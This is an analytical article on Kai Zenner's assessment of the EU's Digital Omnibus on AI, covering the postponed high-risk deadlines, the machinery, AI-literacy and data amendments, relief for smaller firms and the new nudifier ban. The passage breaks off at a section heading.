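# Kai Zenner's analysis of the Digital Omnibus changes to the EU AI Act

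## Kai Zenner, the AI Act and the path of the Digital Omnibus on AI

Kai Zenner is head of office and digital policy adviser to Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) group. He is also a prominent public commentator on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which has been in force since 1 August 2024. The Digital Omnibus on AI is a regulation that amends the AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026. It mainly postpones the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems by a year or more. Zenner had accepted the case for a small delay before the Commission proposed one. He was less positive about the finished law, telling a conference in Hamburg in July 2026 that this kind of simplification does not fix how the EU makes laws.

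Zenner joined Voss's office in mid-2017, after working in Brussels for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, according to Table.Media's profile *Kai Zenner* (2023). He had studied law and political science. On the AI Act he negotiated for Voss at the technical level, where assistants and officials work through a draft before the politicians settle what remains. He also reported on the state of the talks on LinkedIn, X and his own blog, saying he wanted to make the process a little more transparent. Some people in Brussels did not welcome this. The other files he lists in *Europäische Souveränität*, his slides for a September 2025 talk, include the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), the ePrivacy Regulation and the AI Liability Directive.

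Zenner's account of the AI Act is therefore that of a participant. In a 2024 interview with the lawyer Feyo Sickinghe (*AI Act in progress*), he recalled that the negotiators could not agree in 2023 on how companies should label or watermark AI-generated content. Article 50 of the Act therefore states a principle and leaves the detail to a code of practice. The negotiators also failed to agree on a one-stop shop for dealing with the authorities, and Zenner thought the resulting governance structure too complex. A year later he told Ramsha Jahangir (2025, *Addressing Questions Over Europe's AI Act, Digital Sovereignty, and More*) that the EPP and the liberals had called the Act's timetable too ambitious from the start, but that others had dismissed the concern. This recollection flatters his own side, though the delays that followed suggest the concern was justified.

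Zenner has been interested in how the EU makes law for at least as long as he has been interested in AI. *Kai Zenner*, a profile by the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, notes that he campaigns "in his individual capacity" for reform of the Parliament and for a return to Better Regulation, the EU's own rules on impact assessment, consultation and later evaluation. With J. Scott Marcus and Kamil Sekut, he also compiles a dataset of the EU's digital laws for the Centre for European Policy Studies. He gave totals of 116 existing digital laws in 2024, 101 in force as of April 2025, and 171 in September 2026. New legislation cannot explain the initial fall, so the rules for counting have presumably changed. The figures are therefore better evidence that the EU has many digital laws than of how fast their number has grown.

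Zenner's public analysis is not the Parliament's position, and it is not necessarily that of his employer, Axel Voss. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, which Zenner wrote with the democracy and technology analyst Maria Koomen, includes a note that his views are personal (Zenner and Koomen, 2026). In the interview with Jahangir, however, he described what "Axel and I" would support, so that statement counts for both men. Voss helped to negotiate the Omnibus as the EPP's shadow rapporteur, the member who follows a file and negotiates on it for a political group, so Zenner was judging a law that his employer had helped to write. In April 2026, Voss and his liberal counterpart, Svenja Hahn, publicly defended one of its most disputed parts, the treatment of AI in industrial products, in *Simplifying AI without reducing protection* (Hahn and Voss, 2026). That article is evidence of Voss's views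 but not of Zenner's.

### The AI Act and its high-risk rules

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems are legal but must meet a long list of requirements. Chatbots and image generators mostly face transparency rules, so that people can tell when they are dealing with a machine or looking at artificial content. The Act leaves nearly all other uses, such as spam filters, unregulated. General-purpose AI models, the large models on which many other products run, have their own rules. The Omnibus changes several of these sets of rules, but the high-risk rules made it urgent.

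An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it is or belongs to. Annex III to the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, the marking of exams and border control. In *Simplification of EU digital laws*, the slides for his Hamburg talk, Zenner (2026) points out that two of these uses, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, are in finance. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. An AI system that is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the law requires an outside body to check the product before sale.

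Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has another firm develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. For example, a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants must manage risks over the product's whole life, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation and build in automatic logs. It must design the software so that a person can oversee and overrule it, and so that it reaches an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before the first sale, the firm must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets all these requirements, and then register the system in an EU database. After the sale, it must keep monitoring the system's performance. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, describes the core of this as "stringent ex ante duties", since a provider must meet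 most of them before it may sell the system.

The Act doesn't specify a number for the level of accuracy appropriate for software that ranks job applicants. Harmonised standards are meant to supply this kind of detail. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write technical specifications for the law's requirements. Once it has published the reference to a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity under Article 40, which means the authorities must assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Standards are voluntary. A provider may prove compliance in some other way, but it then has to work out for itself what the law requires and bears the risk of getting it wrong.

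Zenner lists conformity through standards among the things that work in the AI Act. On the same slide, he complains that AI does not fit the product-safety approach because it keeps changing after release. These remarks are in some tension, since the standards mechanism in Article 40 comes from that approach. Most likely, he approves of standards as a way to make vague duties concrete but doubts the system they belong to, in which a finished product is approved once. Either way, the mechanism helps a provider only if the standards exist when the duties begin.

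The original calendar left limited time for that. According to Cooley's *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies* (2025), the high-risk rules were to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. These dates were two and three years after the Act entered into force.

### Why the Commission reopened the Act, and how the Omnibus became law

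By the autumn of 2025, preparations for the AI Act were behind schedule. Maria Niestadt of the Parliament's research service summarises the Commission's case in a briefing (Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Harmonised standards for the high-risk requirements, guidance and other compliance tools were missing. Member states were late in naming the national authorities that would enforce the Act and the bodies that carry out conformity assessments. The Commission concluded from its consultations that companies and public authorities faced a heavier burden than it had expected. Business representatives wanted a new timeline for the high-risk rules, but NGOs and citizens opposed this. Small and medium-sized firms asked for guidance and support tools more than for changes to the law.

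The Commission also had a broader motive, having promised in February 2025 to cut regulatory burdens for the sake of competitiveness. That aim owed much to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the European economy. The Commission expected the Omnibus to save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. Just over half, €222.75 million, would come from relieving companies of the duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. The later start of the high-risk rules accounted for between €68 million and €204 million. Missing standards can explain that postponement, but the largest saving is unrelated to them, so the estimates reflect the competitiveness aim more than the lack of standards.

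The Commission published a second proposal on the same day, and the two are easy to confuse because both are called "Digital Omnibus". MediaLaws' *Digital Omnibus Legislative Tracker* lists the AI proposal as COM(2025) 836 and the other, the data omnibus, as COM(2025) 837. According to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, the second proposal would amend the GDPR and cybersecurity laws and gather the rules on non-personal data into the Data Act. The data omnibus is still under negotiation. The member states agreed their position only on 21 October 2026, as Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. According to Zenner's slides, the Parliament's plenary vote is due in February 2027 and the talks between the institutions in the summer of 2027.

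Zenner sometimes discusses the AI regulation and the data omnibus together. One Hamburg slide lists five benefits of "the Digital Omnibus" for banks and insurers, but only the later high-risk deadlines and the relief for smaller companies belong to the AI regulation. The single portal for reporting incidents, the common deadline for reporting data breaches and the new GDPR basis for training AI on sensitive data come from the data omnibus, which is not yet law. His comment that almost all of this is procedural therefore covers measures from both, not the AI regulation alone.

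The AI proposal moved quickly by EU standards. The Council, representing the member states' governments, settled its negotiating mandate on 13 March 2026, and the Parliament's committees for the internal market and for civil liberties adopted a joint report five days later. The full Parliament then backed its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May. Parliament approved the result on 16 June by 423 votes to 57. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) records 174 abstentions, which suggest that the compromise had lost some goodwill. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported, and the regulation entered into force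 on 27 July.

That was six days before the original high-risk rules would have started to apply to Annex III systems. Caroli (2025), in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, had warned about this deadline. If the law had come too late, the old rules would have taken effect on 2 August and gone out of force a few months later, which would have been worse for legal certainty than either timetable alone. She had reason to worry, because the Parliament had needed almost nine months just to adopt its mandate on an earlier omnibus about sustainability rules.

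### Zenner's statements on the Omnibus

Zenner has commented on these events over several years and in several kinds of publication. The dates matter because he first discussed a delay that nobody had yet proposed and later a text that the institutions had already agreed on.

| Date | Kind | Stage of the Omnibus | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Interview with Sickinghe | No proposal yet | Governance of the AI Act and its overlaps with other laws |
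| 15 June 2025 | Podcast interview with Jahangir | Five months before the proposal | Whether to delay the AI Act, and by how much |
| 22 September 2025 | Slides by Zenner | Two months before the proposal | The number of digital laws, the Draghi report and European sovereignty |
| 2 July 2026 | Slides by Zenner | Three days after the Council's approval | Both omnibus proposals and what they leave unsolved |
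| 1 September 2026 | Paper by Zenner and Koomen | Five weeks after entry into force | Enforcement of EU digital law |

Zenner also published a solo article, *Escaping the simplification trap*, in the journal *Computer Law & Security Review* in April 2026. He and Koomen cite it to support their remark that "chaotic deregulation has merely superseded chaotic regulation". Their joint paper is mostly about who should enforce the rules and deals with the Omnibus only briefly. Bertuzzi (2026) covered the paper for Euronews in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, but the direct quotations came from Koomen, so they don't show Zenner's own wording.

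None of the statements in the table comments on the Omnibus article by article. The Hamburg slides come closest, but they cover the content of the AI regulation on a single slide, under six headings with a line or two of text each. They list what Zenner considers important in the law and, further on, what he finds lacking. His reasons are mainly in the June 2025 interview, where he explained how much delay he could accept, and in the paper with Koomen.

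## Delaying the high-risk rules because standards are missing

Lawmakers who want to delay a rule can suspend it indefinitely, make its start depend on an event such as the publication of a standard, or set a later start date. Companies can plan for a later date, but an indefinite suspension gives them little reason to prepare. The slogan "stop the clock" does not distinguish between these options. Lawyers still use it for the final Omnibus, as in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026), although the law only sets new dates.

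### The delay Zenner would accept in June 2025

Zenner opposed a long pause. In his interview with Jahangir, he said only a "very, very small and targeted delay or extension" was justified. Neither he nor Voss wanted to reopen the Act's political decisions, which a strong majority had backed.

Zenner argued for a short extension because he thought the timetable had been too ambitious from the start. Member states had to set up authorities, the Commission had to build up its AI Office, companies needed risk-management systems, and the standards bodies had to write the standards. He did not believe all this could happen in one or two years.

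He also worried that an unexplained delay could suggest that the EU no longer believed in its own law. The Commission was under pressure from industry and the US government, and he had heard that some of its officials wanted to bring enforcement of the Act into the tariff talks with the Trump administration. He therefore wanted the Commission to say exactly what it was delaying and why, and all the institutions to agree to go no further. He also wanted the Commission to stop blaming only the member states and companies, and to admit that the AI Office could not yet fully enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models. Finally, he wanted it to set out a plan for the added time. For example, it could ask for six more months, explain what it would do in them and promise to be ready at the end.

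The six months come from an example Zenner gave of how the Commission might explain itself. That example concerned the AI Office and general-purpose models. He gave no maximum delay for the high-risk rules.

### The Commission's conditional start

In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of tools that help companies comply, with a final deadline after which the rules would apply regardless. These tools could include harmonised standards, Commission guidelines and common specifications, which are technical requirements that the Commission can adopt itself when suitable standards are lacking.

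The Commission would first judge whether adequate tools were available and then confirm this in a formal decision. The rules would apply to Annex III systems six months after the decision, and to Annex I systems twelve months after it. If the decision came late or never came, the rules would start on a long-stop date anyway. With D as the date of the decision, the start dates were:

- **Annex III:** the earlier of D + 6 months and 2 December 2027
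- **Annex I:** the earlier of D + 12 months and 2 August 2028

If the Commission had decided on 15 January 2027 that the tools were adequate, a company selling credit-scoring software to banks (an Annex III use) would have had to comply six months later, on 15 July. If the decision had come on 1 September 2027, the six months would have run to 1 March 2028, but the long-stop date of 2 December 2027 falls first, so the company would have had to comply then, with only three months' notice. With no decision at all, it would have had to comply on that same day without the tools.

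The decision could therefore change the start date only if it came before 2 June 2027 for Annex III systems, or before 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems.

The advantage of this design was that the rules could start as soon as companies had the means to follow them, but nobody knew when that would be. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* objects that businesses would have no firm date, and that the Commission could keep moving the deadlines even after the law had passed. The first objection is fair. Six months is a short time in which to build a risk-management system and write the technical documentation, so a cautious company would have had to prepare for the earliest plausible date, while others risked planning for the latest. The second objection is slightly overstated, because the Commission could bring the start forward but could not push it past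 the long-stop date.

Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the Parliament, pointed out a worse problem on the day of the proposal. If the rules started only once the standards were ready, companies would have a reason to slow the standards down. This worry was realistic because company experts help write European standards. Caroli was also surprised that a Commission decision could make a regulation apply earlier, and at first thought the idea "a sort of legal abomination".

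### Fixed dates in the final law

Soares (2026) reports in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that by the spring of 2026, the positions of both the Parliament and the Council pointed to December 2027 and August 2028. Fixed dates appealed to industry because companies can budget, hire and sign contracts around them, and to the Parliament because legislators, rather than the Commission, decide when their law applies.

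The final regulation keeps the Commission's two outer dates and drops the trigger.

| | Annex III systems | Annex I systems |
|---|---|---|
| Original AI Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's proposal | 6 months after a decision, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 12 months after a decision, 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Final law | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Delay | 16 months | 12 months |

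This only postpones the high-risk rules. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the delay as a broad pause on AI regulation, and Freshfields advises them to use the extra time because their duties have not changed.

Without the trigger, the start date no longer depends on whether the standards are ready. The rules for credit scoring will start in December 2027, even if the standards are ready early that year or still unfinished by then. This largely removes the incentive that worried Caroli, since slowing the standards no longer gains a company any time under the law, although late standards could still help it argue for another postponement. The drawback is that every company now gets the longest delay that the Commission's mechanism would have allowed.

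The rules were delayed because standards were missing, but the new dates therefore no longer depend on when the standards are ready. In recital 40, part of the law's introductory text, the lawmakers say that the Commission should have the support tools in place "in due time". Recitals help to interpret a law but do not create duties of their own, so a company that still has no standard to follow in December 2027 could not use recital 40 to put off compliance.

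### Systems already on the market

The start date also determines which systems the high-risk rules will cover. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that reaches the market before the rules start has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The original Act contained this exemption, with a cut-off of 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moves the cut-off for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, which extends the exemption to systems released in the sixteen months between those dates.

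The exemption covers a whole type and model. According to recital 39 of the final regulation, a provider that lawfully put one unit on the market before the cut-off may keep selling units of the same design. For example, a company that first sells a credit-scoring product to private banks on 1 November 2027 can still sell the same version in 2030 without a conformity assessment, while a rival that launches an equivalent product on 10 December 2027 has to meet every requirement. Even with the exemption, providers and users of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

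Critics expect companies to take advantage of this. Caroli told Soares that a hiring system launched before the cut-off could remain outside the Act indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the Parliament, argued that the incentive to launch early is strongest for the riskiest systems, because they carry the most obligations. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, thought some companies would rush risky products out before late 2027 to avoid the cost of compliance.

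The incentive exists, but its effect is hard to predict. The exemption lasts only while the design stays largely unchanged, and Zenner points out that AI products change often. A provider that rebuilds its credit-scoring model in 2028 would need a full conformity assessment, so many exempt products may not stay exempt for long. But the rule also gives providers a reason to keep selling an old model instead of offering a better one. Zenner raised none of this in the 2025 interview or on his Hamburg slides, so the objection comes from Caroli, Lagodinsky and Vranken.

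### Whether missing standards justify a delay

The lawmakers gave both missing standards and missing national authorities as reasons for the delay. Caroli agrees that both were late but thinks the public debate put too much of the blame on standards. Since standards are voluntary, the Act could legally apply without them, but it needs national authorities to enforce it. She considers the member states' lateness the more substantial factor.

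Her legal point holds for most Annex III systems. A company selling credit-scoring software, for example, carries out its own conformity assessment and may use any sound method. The point is weaker for biometric systems such as remote facial recognition. Article 43 of the AI Act lets their providers assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they must use an outside assessment body, and member states were late in naming those too. A biometrics company could therefore have had no practical way to bring its product to market. Some product-safety laws also let manufacturers choose an assessment procedure that relies on harmonised standards, so a missing standard can rule out a cheaper option there as well.

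Caroli is right about what the law needs to function, but the companies' complaint about missing standards is a better argument for giving them more time than the lack of authorities is. Without a standard, it is harder for a software company to know how much checking of its training data is enough. Missing authorities are a good reason to expect weak enforcement, but they don't make the checking itself any harder.

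The Commission shares the responsibility for the missing tools because it writes the guidelines and common specifications named in its proposal. According to Recital 40 of the final regulation, these were late, as were the standards. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) made a similar complaint for the technology industry in February 2026, saying that the standards would not be ready, guidance was still pending and several member states were still setting up their authorities.

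Zenner's view is closer to Caroli's than to that of people who blame missing standards alone. He mentioned standardisation in the interview with Jahangir, but he tied his support for a small delay to the creation of "a sufficient governance structure". He also began his list of unfinished work with the national authorities and the AI Office. The main difference is that Caroli uses this point to correct a public debate that mostly blamed the standards, whereas Zenner used it to defend a short extension.

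Critics of the Omnibus suspect that lobbying mattered more than either reason. Soares cites an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that 69% of the Commission meetings it covered in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with NGOs. These figures are good evidence of unequal access, but they don't show that the practical problems were a pretext, since Caroli, who has criticised much of the Omnibus, accepts that the standards and the authorities were late.

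### The state of the standards and the new request

The standards were still missing when the Omnibus became law in July 2026. Freshfields wrote that month that the standards would not be ready for the original August deadline. The new law does not set a date for finishing them.

The Omnibus does add a duty to Article 40 for the Commission to ask the European standards bodies, "without undue delay", for documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product-safety law together. The maker of an AI-based medical device, for example, could then follow one set of specifications for both its AI and medical-device duties, without having to test and document the same thing twice. If the documents are harmonised standards, following them would create a presumption of conformity with both laws.

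This may save manufacturers much work, but it will not fill the gap quickly. Recital 21 of the final regulation says the joint documents should build on harmonised standards that the Commission has already listed in the Official Journal, so the basic AI standards have to come first. The words "without undue delay" also apply to the Commission's request, not to the standards bodies' work.

The Commission's own guidance has firmer deadlines. By 1 August 2027 the Commission must explain how companies can fit the AI Act's risk and quality management into the systems they already run under product-safety law. By 2 September 2027, only three months before the rules start for Annex III systems, it must publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale.

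### The enacted delay and Zenner's 2025 test

The enacted delay is hard to call "very, very small". It adds sixteen months to the original two-year transition period for Annex III systems, making it two-thirds longer, and twelve months to the original three-year period for Annex I systems, making it a third longer.

The postponement is more convincing as a targeted measure. It covers the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them and the duties of the companies involved, but does not change the dates for general-purpose models. The Commission could have kept the whole Omnibus just as narrow. Caroli noted that a separate "quick fix" to Article 113, which contains the Act's start dates, might have passed within a couple of months. The Commission instead combined the postponement with other amendments, which reopened parts of the Act unrelated to those dates.

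The Omnibus only partly meets Zenner's other conditions, which were about candour and planning. The recitals give clear reasons for the delay. They also call for adequate staff, money and technical resources for the AI Office, but they do not list a shortage there as one of the causes. The Commission's proposal estimated that the Office would need 53 full-time posts, 15 of them from internal redeployment. These posts were for new tasks under the Omnibus, so they would not make up for the lack of capacity that Zenner had described in 2025. The planning is also incomplete, because there are deadlines for the guidance but not for the standards.

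Zenner nevertheless welcomed the result. His Hamburg slides of July 2026 list the later deadlines among the good news for the financial sector because they "give compliance teams breathing room". He does not compare the sixteen-month delay with his earlier position. He may have decided that companies needed longer than he first thought, or he may just have been telling an audience interested in finance what banks and insurers would gain. His reservation on the slides is that the Omnibus changes when a firm must comply without changing the requirements.

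Another slide, headed "No working governance system", is more relevant to his original argument. In it, he writes that neither the EU nor the member states can staff or fund the system the Act requires. He had accepted a delay in 2025 so that they could build one. The delay itself provides no money for inspectors, so whether it serves that purpose depends on what the Commission and national governments spend before December 2027.

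## The other amendments in Zenner's summary

Besides the later deadlines, Zenner lists five amendments on his Hamburg slide about the AI regulation. Three of them, on AI literacy, sensitive data and smaller companies, come from the Commission's proposal. Parliament and the Council added the other two during the negotiations. One changes the rules for machinery, and the other bans "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), differs from the proposal on all five subjects, though only slightly on smaller companies.

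| Subject | Original AI Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | High-risk rules apply directly, alongside machinery law | No change | Machinery law applies, with AI requirements to follow by 2 August 2028 |
| AI literacy | Companies must ensure a sufficient level among staff, as best they can | Authorities encourage companies to act | Companies must support AI literacy but need not guarantee a level |
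| Special-category data | Providers of high-risk systems may use it against bias | Extends this to all AI systems and models, with a looser test | Extends this to all AI systems and models, if strictly necessary |
| Smaller companies | Some relief for small and medium-sized firms | Extends much of it to somewhat larger firms | Mostly as proposed |
| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | No specific ban | No change | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

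### Machinery

The Omnibus moves the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of Annex I. High-risk AI in products covered by Section A laws must meet the AI Act's requirements directly, in addition to those of the product law. Under Section B laws, such as those on civil aviation, most of the AI Act does not apply directly, and the EU instead writes matching requirements into the sector's own law.

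An autonomous forklift might use cameras and a trained model to detect people and brake. If machinery law requires an outside body to check the braking system, that system is high-risk. Under the original Act, the manufacturer would have had to follow both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's requirements on training data, logs and human oversight. Now the manufacturer follows only the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that Parliament or the Council can block. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

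Zenner writes that the move lets the sector's rules "apply first". The phrase is a little misleading because it suggests that the AI Act's requirements apply afterwards. Only a few of the Act's provisions still cover the forklift directly, including the test for whether its AI is high-risk.

Parliament wanted to move every law in Section A, including those on medical devices and radio equipment. According to Agence Europe's *AI omnibus European Commission confident of agreement*, at least seven member states opposed this, among them Spain, Denmark and the Netherlands, while a German state secretary recommended moving only the industrial rules. The talks broke down over the issue in late April 2026. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported that the negotiators stopped after 12 hours. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Trilogue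 Breakdown*, German Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the EU's rules a "corset" on industrial AI, but his coalition partner, the Social Democrats, urged their members of the European Parliament to oppose the change. The dispute also held up the postponement of the high-risk rules, which was part of the same proposal.

Six days before the talks failed, Hahn and Voss defended moving all of Section A. They said it was a response to competition at a time when layers of regulation were weakening Europe, not an attack on consumers or workers. Industry groups added practical reasons. ZVEI's *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026), from the German electrical and digital industry association, cites a shortage of standards and assessment bodies, and warns that compulsory outside checks could cause bottlenecks without making products safer.

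The opponents thought the change would weaken protection and split up the rules. *Simplification Without Deregulation*, a paper by Denmark, Slovenia and Spain, compares the Machinery Regulation with the AI Act. Both aim at safety, but the Machinery Regulation does not specify how a company should manage training data, and it requires a register of complaints where the AI Act requires a full monitoring system. For the forklift, there could be no explicit rule that the training images must show enough people crouching or partly hidden behind shelves. The three governments also warned that each sector would need its own AI standards, which would multiply the delays the Omnibus was meant to address.

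The compromise of 7 May moved machinery out of Section A but left medical devices and the other products there. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that limit particular AI Act duties for these remaining products where product law already gives equivalent protection. Zenner does not list this power, although it could affect more kinds of product than moving machinery does.

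DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the end of "double conformity assessment" for machinery, which it says will save a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in the first year. That estimate is probably too optimistic. The AI Act already made its requirements part of a Section A product's existing assessment, so the manufacturer did not need two separate assessments. The Commission must also put much the same requirements into machinery law, so a forklift company may save on paperwork but will still have to check its training data.

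The final text also addresses some of the critics' concerns. The new machinery requirements must cover data governance, quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Until specific standards exist for AI in machinery, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) still complains of a "two-year limbo" in Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*. The machinery move did not cause that delay, because the postponed AI Act rules would not have applied to the forklift before August 2028 either.

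The move matters more if the Commission misses its deadline. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial trade unions, objects that the AI Act's safeguards no longer apply automatically. Under Section A, the forklift company's duties would have started in August 2028 whatever the Commission did, but under Section B they depend on the delegated acts. Standards could not replace those acts, as ETUC points out, because they explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one.

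### AI literacy

AI literacy means the skills and knowledge that people need to use AI sensibly. The original Article 4 required providers and deployers (the organisations that use AI systems) to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of it. The Commission wanted to replace this with a duty on itself and the member states to "encourage" companies to do so. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) noted that companies would then have had no legal obligation.

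The final law keeps the obligation but weakens it. Companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. For example, a recruitment agency that uses software to rank applicants must still take steps to help its recruiters understand it. The Commission and the member states must support these efforts, and the Commission must publish practical examples.

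Zenner describes the duty as "partially shifted to the Commission and Member States". The Commission proposed a full shift but did not get it. Companies keep a weaker version of their own duty, while the authorities gain a new duty to help them, so "shifted" is not quite accurate. The Commission's estimate of the savings assumed that the companies' duty would disappear, so the actual savings will probably be smaller.

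### Special-category data

The GDPR gives extra protection to special-category data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. This can make it hard to find out whether an AI system discriminates. For example, a bank that doesn't know its customers' ethnic origin cannot easily test whether its credit-scoring model treats ethnic groups differently. The original AI Act therefore let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary.

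The Commission proposed to extend this permission to deployers, and to AI systems and models that are not high-risk. It also wanted to drop the word "strictly". The final Article 4a keeps the extension but restores the stricter test. A company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once it has corrected the bias.

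Article 4a allows the use of special-category data only to detect and correct bias, so Zenner's summary is wrong to describe the amendment as an explicit basis for using such data "for development & bias detection". The bank may use data on ethnic origin to test its credit-scoring model for bias during development, but it may not rely on Article 4a to train the model on customers' health data just because this would predict defaults better.

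The broader permission is in the data omnibus, which is not yet law. Zenner's next slide correctly lists new GDPR exceptions for "AI development and operation" under that proposal, so he most likely confused the two proposals when he shortened them for the slide. A company that relied on his summary could start training on data it has no legal basis to use. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that the member states' negotiating position would also open up personal data for AI training.

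### Relief for smaller companies

The original Act let small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) submit simplified technical documentation for high-risk systems. The Omnibus extends this to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the SME category. The Commission must produce a simplified form, and the outside assessment bodies must accept it. The law sets no deadline for producing the form.

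The changes to quality management are more limited. Previously, only microenterprises could meet some of the requirements in a simplified way. Now all SMEs without partner or linked companies can, but small mid-caps cannot. They get only an assurance that their quality management may be proportionate to their size, which the original Act already allowed for every provider.

Zenner summarises the relief as "simplified documentation and proportionate quality management". This is accurate, but it omits the lower maximum fine, which may be the most valuable part for a small mid-cap. For most breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small mid-caps it is now whichever is lower. If a small mid-cap has a turnover of €100 million, its maximum falls from €15 million to €3 million. The Commission wanted to apply the same rule to banned practices,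 but the final law does not do so for small mid-caps.

### The ban on nudifier apps and AI-generated child abuse material

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Most of the Omnibus gives companies relief or more time, but this ban is the only item on Zenner's list that clearly makes the AI Act stricter.

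The ban covers general image generators as well as apps built to make such images. A company that sells a general generator breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce these images without significant technical changes and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. Safeguards might include filters on prompts and outputs and a way to act on reports of misuse. The company does not have to make misuse impossible, but it cannot ignore a simple rewording that reliably gets past its filter.

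Whether a deployer breaks the ban depends on their purpose. A studio that uses an image generator for ordinary advertising does not break it just because the generator has poor safeguards. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes private use, so it does not cover someone who makes sexual deepfakes at home, though that person may still be committing a crime under national law.

Under the heading "New nudifyer ban", Zenner mentions only a new risk "in the area of CSAM" (child sexual abuse material). That description is too narrow, because the ban on intimate images also protects adults, and the law's recitals identify women as the main victims.

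### Amendments missing from the list

The biggest omission from Zenner's summary is the AI Office's wider role. The original Act let the Office supervise an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. The Omnibus makes the Office solely responsible for most of these systems, including those built on a model from another company in the same corporate group. It also gives the Office responsibility for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission had wanted to define the Office's enforcement powers later, but the final law sets them out in detail, including inspections and fines. Many AI systems from financial institutions remain with national supervisors, so the change mattered less to Zenner's Hamburg audience. The omission is still surprising, because Zenner considers the Act's governance unworkable.

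Zenner also leaves out the narrower definition of a safety component, which Euronews (2026) counted among the main changes. AI used only for convenience, performance or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts as one. Software that plans the forklift's route to save battery power would not be high-risk, but the braking system would still be, because its failure could injure someone.

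Under the original Act, providers who judged that a system with a sensitive use was not high-risk still had to register it in the EU database. An example is recruitment software that only sorts applications by file type. The Commission wanted to abolish this duty, but the final law keeps it with a shorter form. Providers no longer have to publish a summary of why they consider the system exempt, though they must still document their assessment and show it to the authorities on request. The public can still see that a company has claimed the exemption, but has less information with which to challenge it.

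Member states have also gained another year, until 2 August 2027, to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new AI systems under official supervision. The Commission had not proposed this extension.

Article 50 requires providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can recognise it as artificial. This duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems, according to IAPP's *AI Act Omnibus*. The Commission had proposed giving systems already on the market until 2 February 2027, but the final law gave them only until 2 December 2026, so they must now mark their output too.

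## What Zenner says the Omnibus leaves unsolved, and his remedies

Zenner's central criticism is that the Omnibus simplifies the rules without reforming them. He uses "simplification" to mean changing how a company files its paperwork and when it has to comply, whereas reform would change what the company has to do, who supervises it and how the EU makes its laws. The Jacques Delors Centre notes that the Commission wants to cut administrative burdens by 25% for all companies, and by 35% for small and medium-sized ones, by 2030. These targets favour simplification because the Commission can show progress more easily by shortening a form than by clarifying a definition.

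The distinction doesn't fit every amendment. The ban on nudifier apps changes the substance of the law, and so does the decision to stop applying the AI Act directly to machinery. The distinction fits much better for banks and insurers, the subject of Zenner's Hamburg talk.

### What works and what does not in the AI Act

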